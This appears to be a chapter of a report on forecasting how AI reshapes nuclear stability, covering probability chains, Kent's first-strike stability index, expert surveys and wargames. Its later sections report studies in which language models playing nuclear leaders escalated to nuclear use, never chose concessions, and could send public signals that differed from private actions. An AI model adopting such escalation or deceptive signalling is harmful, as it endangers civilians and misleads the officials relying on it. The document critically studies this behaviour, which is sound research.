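The diagram cannot show which loop will dominate. That depends on how strongly each state reacts, as in Richardson's arms race equations, and on how long each reaction takes. The history of the American F-117 stealth aircraft, recounted by Ellison and colleagues, shows how slow a complete loop can be. Soviet-made missiles shot down American bombers over Vietnam and many Israeli aircraft in 1973. The United States responded with the F-117, which radar could hardly detect, and air defences over Yugoslavia shot one down in 1999.

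With AI, some of the loops could run much faster than others. A can retrain its software on pictures of B's new decoys in days or weeks, but B may need ten years to dig enough tunnels. B could therefore adopt launch on warning as a stopgap and still have it when the tunnels are finished and it is no longer needed.

### The probability of a chain

A planner can also assign a probability to each step on one path through the wheel. Suppose there is a 0.4 probability that A's software works well enough to matter. If it does, B adopts launch on warning with probability 0.5, and if B does that, an arms agreement fails with probability 0.5. The probability of the whole path is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10.

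These estimates are uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If the first probability could be between 0.3 and 0.5, and the other two between 0.3 and 0.7, the result could be between about 0.03 and 0.25, a ninefold range. It would reach either extreme only if all three estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent and every value in each range were equally likely, the result would fall between roughly 0.05 and 0.17 nine times in ten. But the same person often makes all three estimates, and the errors are then probably not independent, because someone who overrates the software will probably overrate the reaction to it as well.

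A prediction of one particular third-order consequence is therefore weak, even if every step is plausible, but it can still be likely that some third-order consequence will occur. If a capability could lead to 20 such consequences, each independent and with a probability of 0.10, the chance of at least one occurring is 88 percent.

The agreement could fail in other ways, so the 0.10 is also not its overall probability of failure. The table adds invented figures for these other ways.

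| What happens first | Probability | Chance that the agreement then fails | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software matters and B adopts launch on warning | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| The software matters but B does not adopt it | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| The software does not matter | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.31 |

The path accounts for about a third of the total risk (0.10 of 0.31). A perfect ban on the software would reduce the risk by only 0.06, to 0.25, because some of the agreements that fail along this path would have failed anyway. Reporting 0.10 as the benefit of a ban would therefore exaggerate it.

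Cross-impact analysis handles events that influence each other. According to The Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, the first programs, which Gordon and Hayward described in 1968, picked events in random order, determined whether each one happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the others. The programs repeated this many times and counted the results.

Suppose launch on warning starts with a probability of 0.3 and failure of the agreement with a probability of 0.5. If B adopts launch on warning, the probability of failure rises to 0.7, and if the agreement fails, the probability of launch on warning rises to 0.5. Over many runs, launch on warning occurs 35 percent of the time and failure 53 percent. But the expert who gave the original 0.5 may already have allowed for launch on warning. If so, the program has counted its influence twice, and the increase from 50 to 53 percent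 is an error. The method also needs many judgments, since with 20 events experts must consider 380 possible influences of one event on another.

### Scenarios and net assessments

Scenario planning puts less weight on probabilities and more on finding plans that would work in several different futures. The *Futures Timeline* dates its first use in futures studies to 1960, by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. In the launcher example, the two main uncertainties are whether A's software works and whether B believes it does, which gives four scenarios. If the software fails but B believes it works, launch on warning adds danger for no benefit. If the software works but B does not believe it does, B is exposed without knowing it. Keeping some launchers on the road at all times costs money in all four scenarios, but it protects B in the two where the software is only moderately good or does not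 work.

People may find a detailed story more likely than a vague one because it is easier to picture, although every added detail makes it less likely. Andrew Krepinevich, an American defence analyst, writes scenarios with exact dates for a world with three nuclear great powers. In one, India carries out a successful pre-emptive nuclear strike on Pakistan in February 2041. In another, which starts from the same crisis, India mobilises its nuclear forces instead, setting off a mobilisation race among the United States, China and Russia. An exact date requires the writer to say which weapons would exist by then, and giving one crisis two endings discourages readers from treating either as a forecast.

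Language models can now produce large numbers of scenarios. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American research institute, used GPT-5.1 to simulate cases that included an American nuclear build-up and a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam. The runs varied assumptions such as alliance unity and leaders' appetite for risk. This covers more combinations than a human writer could, but every run relies on the same model's assumptions about how leaders behave, so agreement among the runs is not independent evidence.

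Net assessment compares whole military systems over many years. The Pentagon opened an office for it in 1973. Practitioners examine how each side's strengths would work against the other's weaknesses, and their results depend heavily on what they choose to compare. In a net assessment of strategic forces, Krepinevich keeps the Cold War list of nuclear missiles, bombers and defences but adds long-range precision-guided conventional weapons, because some of these can now do what once required nuclear weapons. An assessor who left them out would count A's nuclear warheads correctly but miss the conventional missiles that, with good tracking software, most threaten B's launchers.

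### A measure of the incentive to strike first

Analysts have modelled nuclear exchanges since the 1950s. *Stability* (1958) used a mathematical model of surprise attack to judge proposals for inspection systems. Glenn Kent, a retired American air force general, later objected that the usual test of deterrence was one-sided because it measured only whether Moscow would lose more by attacking than by doing nothing. In a crisis, each government would also compare the outcome of striking first with the outcome of being struck first. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (1988), Kent, DeValk and Thaler proposed judging nuclear forces by this comparison. A year later, Kent and David Thaler reduced it to a single number in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*.

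Kent explains the formula in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008. The cost of a nuclear war to one side is

C = D(own) + λ(1 − D(other))

where D is the share of a country's people, industry and other valued assets that the war destroys. The second term counts damage that a side fails to inflict on its enemy. Kent and Thaler set λ at 0.3, since each side cares more about limiting its own losses. If both sides lose 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The index is

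(cost of striking first / cost of striking second) for A × the same ratio for B

An index of 1 means neither side gains anything by striking first, and 0 means one side could start a nuclear war without any loss to itself.

An invented example with two sides, A and B, shows how tracking software changes the index. At the start, each side would lose 70 percent of what it values if it struck first and 80 percent if the other did. The software would then let A destroy most of B's launchers, so A would lose only 30 percent by striking first. If B responds by adopting launch on warning, A's loss from striking first rises to 80 percent.

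| Situation | Cost to A of going first, second | Cost to B of going first, second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking software | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.73 |
| A can track B's launchers | 0.36, 0.89 | 0.76, 1.01 | 0.30 |
| B adopts launch on warning | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.76, 0.86 | 0.85 |

Each ratio is the threshold from Schelling's argument about surprise attack, the probability of an enemy attack above which a side expects to lose less by striking first than by waiting. The software lowers A's threshold from 85 percent to 40 percent. B has gained no new weapon, but its threshold also falls, to 75 percent, because it can now do less damage if it waits to retaliate.

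Kent and his colleagues used the index mainly to compare possible forces, and some of the results surprised them. Putting more submarines to sea early in a crisis raised the index, because it left less for an enemy to destroy. Cutting the number of submarines could lower it. Even cheating on a treaty could help in principle, since missiles in unknown places are hard to attack.

Missile defence was the most controversial case. In one illustration from *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990), each superpower can stop 3,800 warheads. An American first strike would fail, and 3,200 Soviet warheads would get through in reply. A Soviet first strike would leave the United States with 3,800 warheads, all of which the Soviet defence could stop, so Moscow could protect itself only by attacking first. Kent and Thaler's stability index was high when neither side had defences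 and when both had very strong ones, but it fell in between. When Kent showed the results to a senior official in the American missile defence programme, the official pointed near the lowest part of the chart and said, "This is where we want to be." Kent and Thaler concluded that competing defences generally erode stability, though a system small enough to handle only accidental launches and third countries might not.

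The index was designed for two countries. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* extends the idea to every possible coalition of major nuclear powers. The number of possible conflicts grows quickly, from six among three powers (counting one against one and two against one) to 9,330 among nine. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies among three equals, because any two could together gain first-strike superiority over the third. This is a real concern for silos, since two attackers have twice as many warheads. But extra warheads do not help find submarines, and the two attackers would have to trust each other with the plan.

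### Fear and error

The world in which B has adopted launch on warning is the safest of the three by the index, safer even than the one without tracking software, but the formula leaves out the chance that B will fire at a false alarm. Kent treated first-strike stability as only one part of crisis stability, which also depends on stress, wrong information and misread intentions, and he did not think those other factors could be quantified. The index also includes the thresholds for attack but not the probabilities that leaders compare with them, and in a crisis those probabilities may change much faster than the forces do.

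Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that analysts gave these calculations too much weight. He first wrote short stories that led plausibly to a first strike, drawing on history, fiction, wargames and talks with nuclear planners. He then searched research on human reasoning for known kinds of error and arranged the results in a fault tree. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to its possible causes, the reverse of a futures wheel.

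Most of the branches involved desperation or fatalism. A leader might conclude that total war was coming anyway, or that attacking first offered the only chance of survival, however small. Davis also expected leaders under stress to focus on the best or worst case rather than the average, which analysts prefer. Suppose A's first strike has a 75 percent chance of limiting its losses to 10 percent and a 25 percent chance of leaving it with losses of 90 percent. The model uses the average loss, 30 percent. A cautious leader would focus on the possible 90 percent loss and wait, while a desperate one might focus on the 10 percent and attack.

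Davis wanted staffs to prepare information to counter predictable bad ideas, and to remind leaders constantly that even a first strike could not save their country. He accepted that nobody could test his models against real decisions to start a nuclear war. They were useful because they made assumptions about human behaviour explicit enough to dispute.

### How well forecasts have done

Structured surveys of experts go back to the Delphi method, which Olaf Helmer developed at RAND in the late 1950s. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* says the method was meant to replace the "haphazard intuitive gambles" of lone futurists with panels of experts. Ellison and colleagues asked 25 specialists to rank hypersonic missiles, cyberweapons, directed-energy weapons, space systems and AI from 1 to 5 by their effect on strategic stability, and reported the share who gave each a 4 or 5.

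Such a survey shows what worries specialists but provides little evidence about whether they are right. With 25 people, each answer changes the result by four percentage points, and a reported 52 percent could reflect anything from about 32 to 72 percent in a larger group. Ranking also hides the overall level of concern, because an expert who thought all five technologies were nearly harmless would still have to put two of them in the top two places.

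In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities that organisers can later score. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.10 scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. In a 2024 exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear experts gave a median probability of 5 percent that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while the median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 1 percent.

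Even in 2045, it may be unclear whose estimate was closer. If no such catastrophe has occurred, the result will only slightly favour the forecasters, who gave that outcome a probability of 99 percent, over the experts, who gave it 95 percent. Organisers can score forecasts of more frequent events, such as missile tests, much sooner. But people can predict these well by assuming that next year will resemble this year, and a new chain of consequences begins when that assumption fails.

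Predictions about the technology itself have a better record. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, researchers for the US Army, checked forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did better than those about physical effects. This is encouraging for predicting tracking software, but predicting whether a technology will arrive is a different skill from predicting how a rival will respond to it.

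Kent's work on missile defence shows how an analysis can mispredict an opponent's response even if its arithmetic is sound. In 1986 he and Randall DeValk assumed that the Soviet Union would join the United States in building a nationwide defence. In the RAND memoir he called this a "most dubious assumption" in hindsight. Neither country built one, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

### Choosing warning indicators

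Because forecasts of third-order consequences are so uncertain, planners need early indicators that a predicted chain of consequences has begun. A good indicator is likely to appear if the chain has begun and unlikely otherwise. Planners easily forget the second condition and choose indicators that would appear anyway.

In the example, the probability that A's software has mattered and B has adopted launch on warning is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. The table updates this figure the same way as for a missile alarm, using invented probabilities for each observation.

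| Observation | Probability if the chain has begun | Probability if it has not | New probability of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's officials denounce A's surveillance | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| B launches new early-warning satellites | 80% | 50% | 29% |
| B's crews practise firing within minutes of a satellite alarm | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| B does the same and cites A's tracking software in its training manuals | 50% | 5% | 71% |

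The speeches provide almost no evidence, although they would be the easiest sign to collect. Not seeing a sign can also be informative. If A watches closely and sees no such exercises, the probability of the chain falls from 20 percent to 10 percent.

Each link needs its own indicator. For the first, A could test whether its software finds its own launchers when their crews are trying to hide. For B's beliefs, A could look for new camouflage designed to fool image-recognition software rather than human analysts. For the agreement, A could watch whether B stops sending notifications or sends them late. Late or missing notifications alone would not show that tracking software was the cause.

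Dates help to separate causes. China planned its new silos and warning satellites too early for them to be a response to AI-assisted tracking, though they look much like one. An analyst who recorded only that tracking and the build-up were both increasing would have counted this as a success for the prediction that such tracking prompts build-ups.

Signs that take a lot of money or effort to produce are harder to fake. B might stage one quick-launch exercise to frighten A, but it is less likely to retrain its whole missile force for show. Analysts also have to avoid counting the same evidence more than once, for example when three newspapers report one speech.

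It helps to write down in advance which observations would change the estimate and how state A would respond to them. A weak sign might justify a question over a hotline, while a strong one might justify changing A's deployments. A should also consider how its response will look to state B. If A steps up surveillance every time B disperses launchers, B will probably disperse more of them, and A may take this as proof that its original forecast was right.

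## Wargames with human players and with AI players

A wargame includes an opponent with its own plans, whereas a futures wheel or fault tree contains only what its makers thought of. Teams play governments or military staffs in an invented crisis, choose their moves, and learn the results from umpires, who may also introduce new events. The players then explain their aims in a debriefing. Thomas Schelling, who ran such games for American officials in the 1960s, pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. An opposing team can supply some of those things.

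### What a game can and cannot show

A wargame shows which options people think of when they have to act, how they react to surprises, and where they misunderstand each other. Suppose team A announces that it is watching team B's missile launchers only to keep a crisis calm, and B disperses them anyway. The debriefing might reveal that B thought the announcement was a lie, or that B's officers had moved the launchers before anyone read it. These problems need different remedies, but satellite images of the launchers leaving their garrison would not distinguish between them.

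A wargame cannot show how likely a war is. Designers choose a crisis severe enough to be worth playing, and players risk no real losses. Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that games also give players a strong bias toward action. Suppose 30 percent of games end in nuclear use. Even if the players behaved exactly as leaders would, that figure would apply only to disputes that had already reached the crisis that opens the game. If one dispute in 50 got that far, the risk of nuclear use per dispute would be 0.6 percent, but nobody knows whether the right number is one in 50 or one in 5,000.

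*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes *exploratory* games, which examine a new problem, from games that designers run many times to support general conclusions. In an *experimental* game, designers change one condition, such as whether a team has a certain weapon, keep everything else the same, and run the game again. An exploratory game can succeed in a single run, because one surprising reaction proves that it is possible.

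Experiments need far more games. Suppose a new weapon raises the share of games in which someone attacks a nuclear base from 20 to 40 percent. With 20 games per condition, researchers would have only about a 28 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. They would need about 80 games per condition, preferably with new players each time, for an 80 percent chance. League and Dawson say that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had too few control runs or did not properly measure statistical significance.

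### Games with human players

The best-known exploratory game about nuclear war is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in June 1983. The political scientist Paul Bracken describes it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Players used real American war plans, and the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly took part. The American side tried limited nuclear strikes, expecting Moscow to back down. The Soviet team answered with a massive attack, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges. Bracken believes the result persuaded officials to drop several aggressive ideas, but much of the official record is still secret. The game shows that limited strikes can fail in this way, but one run is not enough to estimate how often they would.

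*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) reports a RAND game about a conventional conflict in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to unintended escalation. The players also changed their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve, a kind of reaction that exploratory games are good at finding. As with an automated nuclear threat, a real rival might doubt that the autonomy setting had changed.

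*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports a wargame experiment with 580 players. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command, some learned that their own command was vulnerable, some had both conditions, and some had neither. Overconfidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous than fear of the vulnerability. It encouraged attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, whereas the fear did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons first. Vulnerable teams also became more willing to delegate or automate launch authority, though the game ended too early to show the consequences.

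This is some of the best evidence for the second-order consequences that nuclear theorists predict, because the researchers varied the threat themselves. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* gives the theory less support, reporting that the level of AI capability had no observable effect on players' strategy in randomised crisis games in early 2023. Players combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools regardless. A small set of games could easily miss a moderate effect. The results may also differ because of what the players knew. A weapon that disables nuclear command is a specific threat, while a rival with "more AI" could be dangerous in many ways or none.

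Stanford University's Hoover Institution runs a wargame about a crisis over Taiwan, set in May 2026. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes a session in autumn 2025 in which he played one of China's senior military leaders. His team could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all Chinese ships in the region. No navy had used it in combat, and it had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. The team switched it on but required a human order before it fired. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and killed American personnel, which brought the two countries close to war.

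The malfunction was scripted, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' choice is more informative. Every group kept a human in the loop and held to that decision however dangerous the crisis became. Real commanders with ships under attack might find this harder. They might also misjudge the 95 percent figure. If it means that the system correctly identifies 95 of every 100 contacts, and its errors are independent, the system has a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 contacts.

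### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Language models can play hundreds of wargames in the time people take to play one. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in games among invented nations, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now obsolete.

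In the most discussed recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear action, even a threat, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would escalate the action by one to three steps. Only the model that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

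Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent) and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 16 (76 percent). The table shows the results by model, with percentages calculated from each model's 14 appearances. Wins exclude games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
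|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The 95 percent figure probably overstates how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. It counts every action at or above "Limited Nuclear Use", but two of the higher steps are threats. Payne mentions that models made strategic threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three different games and no model used a nuclear weapon later in them, the true figure is 17 of 21 games, or 81 percent. The counts also include accidents. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began as lesser actions that the simulation escalated, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once.

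The models hardly ever backed down. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them. Nuclear threats and attacks also did little to deter opponents. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

### Objections to the study and the case for it

The rules reward escalation. Each turn, territory moves toward the side that chose the more escalatory action, by an amount that depends on the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side wins outright when the balance reaches 5. If a restrained player lost 0.5 per turn, it would be beaten in ten turns. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but the published scoring has no penalty for civilian deaths, which would dominate a real leader's thinking.

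Some of the briefings also give a player that believes them good reason to consider a nuclear strike. One says that the side that strikes first will probably survive and the side that hesitates faces annihilation. Another tells a government threatened with overthrow that "all options must be considered".

The rules and briefings cannot fully explain the models' behaviour, because different models behaved differently under the same ones. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

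GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and far more aggressive in games with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. But the briefings for the deadline games also described more desperate situations, and he acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the briefings.

Another objection is that the models played leaders who decided alone, whereas a real model would more likely summarise intelligence or draft options for officials who could reject them. Panda and Reddie think games between models should not be treated as wargames at all, because a wargame is a way to study human judgment. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also finds that abstract contests between models offer little insight into real escalation. It proposes giving a model military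 doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human games, and using the results to explore possibilities rather than to predict outcomes.

Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and gives three reasons for the research. First, once researchers know where models resemble human strategists and where they don't, they could run thousands of games to test arms control or alliance arrangements. Second, the games can refine theories of deterrence. GPT-5.2's opponents, for example, treated its signals of restraint as credible and took advantage of them, so credibility made it less safe. Third, armed forces already use AI for intelligence and decision support, and need to know how it reasons about conflict.

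The last reason is the strongest, because 21 games are enough to show that a model's restraint can depend on how someone frames the situation. The first reason requires a comparison with human behaviour that Payne did not make. He also expected newer versions to replace the three models soon, and they have.

### Where the escalation comes from

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. In the 76 about escalation, a model advised a named nuclear-armed state to take one of five actions, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. There was no opponent, score or next turn. Changing the states and adding sentences turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

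The models recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of escalation answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's, because each side in a game has many chances to use a nuclear weapon. His games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. For 95 percent of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 percent. Repetition explains part of the gap, and the rest must come from the game, the models or both.

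Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who consulted a model once would not see this variation. The models chose nuclear threats or use about 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Without human answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether the models were unusually aggressive.

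The fixed options may also have hidden some restraint. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and in 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which the original choice between cooperating and refusing had left out.

League and Dawson let AI players write their own moves in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the players had no assigned goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in two ways, so they cannot say which difference mattered. The table lists the possible explanations and a result that would support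 each.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model's own tendencies (Payne) | Models differ consistently under the same rules and goals |
| Training text full of threats and deterrence theory (Panda and Reddie) | Models escalate less after further training on how wars end and how states accept defeat |
| Goals set by the designer (League and Dawson) | Escalation rises when a player receives a goal instead of choosing one |
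| A fixed list of moves | Escalation rises when a player picks from a list instead of writing its own moves |

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one unchanging model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. They stress that repetition alone cannot reveal a model's bias. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened before, and a thousand runs would have made that result look very reliable.

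Present evidence suggests that game design accounts for much of Payne's headline figure, because the same kinds of model rarely recommend nuclear use when no score depends on it. The models' own tendencies also matter, since the share of nuclear threats and use in the benchmark ranged from 8 to 23 percent across the eight models, which all answered the same questions. Sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike significantly raised that share for only three models, by at most about 8 percentage points. Training could increase or reduce escalation. Panda and Reddie read Payne as attributing escalation to training from human feedback, but he suggests that such training explains GPT-5.2's restraint.

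### AI in games with human players

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025 to test AI as an opponent. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 defence attachés and military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the AI player sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and staged media footage. The response split the NATO players between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

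The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found this behaviour coherent but too rational. The AI player never made a nuclear threat, acted out of humiliation, or took the disproportionate risks they associate with Moscow. The penalty for escalation in its instructions probably explains much of this. Payne's players, whose rules rewarded escalation, used nuclear weapons, whereas Wolfe's player stayed below open war. Both results fit League and Dawson's suspicion that the design of the game matters a great deal.

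The AI player also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas, which Poland does not buy, and it cited a maritime safety convention as the basis for a type of exclusion zone that the convention does not include. The Latvian attaché noticed the legal error, but a less expert team might have spent a turn responding to it.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a test in which AI both ran and played a wargame. In the first phase, AI ran the whole game alone and produced a coherent story, but it made critical procedural mistakes. In the second, it helped human players and umpires, explaining the rules well but applying them inaccurately. Accuracy improved significantly after the organisers rewrote the rules in a structured format. This suggests that AI needs strict rules to judge a game, which is a problem for games about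 political crises, where players often try things that no rule covers.

Panda and Reddie think AI is most useful in supporting roles. It can draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, suggest how an opponent might respond, and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' actions did not match the reasons they gave. This work takes much of a designer's time, so AI could make repeated human games cheaper.

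The American armed forces are trying several of these uses. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes a Naval War College game with over 700 participants that experimented with AI tools for analysing play during the game. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports plans for Marines and others to play against an AI opponent and review their games with a language model. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports a July 2026 game in which an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played Beijing against members of Congress.

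### Testing an AI opponent

An AI player trained on an adversary's doctrine is not necessarily a fair stand-in for that adversary. A planner should first check whether it behaves consistently when the designer makes unimportant changes, such as reordering its options or rewording its briefing. It should also respond to important changes. For example, an AI player for China should treat a first strike against China as less of a threat if the designer gives China many more submarines at sea.

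Comparing an AI player with people is harder. Designers could have specialists on Russia play the same game, put their moves and the AI player's into the same format, and ask other specialists to tell them apart. Reviewers who were only guessing would get 26 or more of 40 sets of moves right about one time in 25, so a score that high would suggest that the AI player is recognisably different from the specialists. A lower score would show only that it resembles specialists' idea of Russia, which may be wrong.

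The range of an AI player's behaviour matters as well as its most common choice. Suppose a real government would take a reckless step on 10 percent of turns. An AI player that always chose the cautious move would match it on 90 percent of turns, but the real government would take at least one reckless step in 41 percent of five-turn games. George Mason's Russia might have passed a test of average behaviour while leaving out the moves that NATO most needed to practise against.

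An AI player's decisions can be compared with those made in historical crises, but the model may simply repeat accounts from its training data. League and Dawson suggest starting from the true record and changing it step by step to see when the model begins to respond to the new facts. Another test would be to record an AI player's predictions before real events, such as a rival's reaction to a military exercise, and score them later. Even a good record on exercises would not prove that it could predict decisions in a nuclear war.

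### Designing games that reach later consequences

Most crisis games end when the crisis does, before many second- and third-order consequences can appear. To study how software for tracking missile launchers affects arsenals and agreements, a planner has to extend the game over years of simulated time. The table gives one possible sequence of events for state A, which has the software, and state B.

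| Turn | Time | What the teams decide | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | B learns of the software and sets its posture and budget | Whether B hides, builds, automates or negotiates |
| 2 | Two years later | A responds to B's changes, and an ally asks A for reassurance | Whether A takes B's precautions for threats |
| 3 | Three years later | Both sides handle a crisis and an uncertain missile warning | Whether the earlier choices leave less time or more |
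| 4 | Six months after the crisis | Each side decides which emergency measures to keep | Whether temporary measures become permanent |
| 5 | Ten years after the start | Weapons ordered in turn 1 enter service, and arms talks begin | Whether the response has outlasted its cause |

The results of each turn should carry over, so that a team that cancelled its tunnels in turn 1 has none in turn 5. CGSR's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), the report of a Livermore wargame on long conflicts, argues that plans for each phase must adapt to what earlier choices reveal about each side's judgment and resolve. Real governments also forget, so the designer could replace half the players before turn 5 and give the newcomers only the written files. This would test whether the newcomers know why B adopted launch on warning and whether anyone considers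 ending it.

Players should not know which turn is the last. A team that expects the game to end can gamble without facing the consequences, as GPT-5.2 may have done in Payne's deadline games. Teams should be free to propose unlisted moves, including negotiations, and the scoring should not favour the more aggressive side. Including finance officials, allies and arms negotiators also helps, because many of the later consequences depend on them.

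A comparison requires at least three versions of the game: one in which A has no tracking software, one in which the software works and B knows it, and one in which the software does not work but B believes it does. If B behaves the same way in the last two, B's belief matters more than A's capability, and a technical limit on the software may not calm B.

A wargame has too many possible paths for planners to play them all. If two teams each have two plausible choices per turn, five turns produce 1,024 possible histories. AI players could run through many of these and identify unexpected ones, and new human teams could then start from a saved position late in the game. Suppose a few AI runs reach turn 4 with both sides still on high alert six months after the crisis. A dozen human teams could each take over from that point. If eight of them kept the alert in place, that would be useful evidence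 of how people behave in that position. But the share of AI runs that reached the position would be weak evidence of how likely a real state is to reach it.

After each turn, before anyone learns what the other side did, every team should write down what it believes about its rival, why it acted as it did, and what it would have done without the software. People often misjudge their own motives, so these answers are not entirely reliable, but they can be checked against the version of the game without the software. If B's teams dig just as many tunnels in that version, the software did not cause the tunnels.
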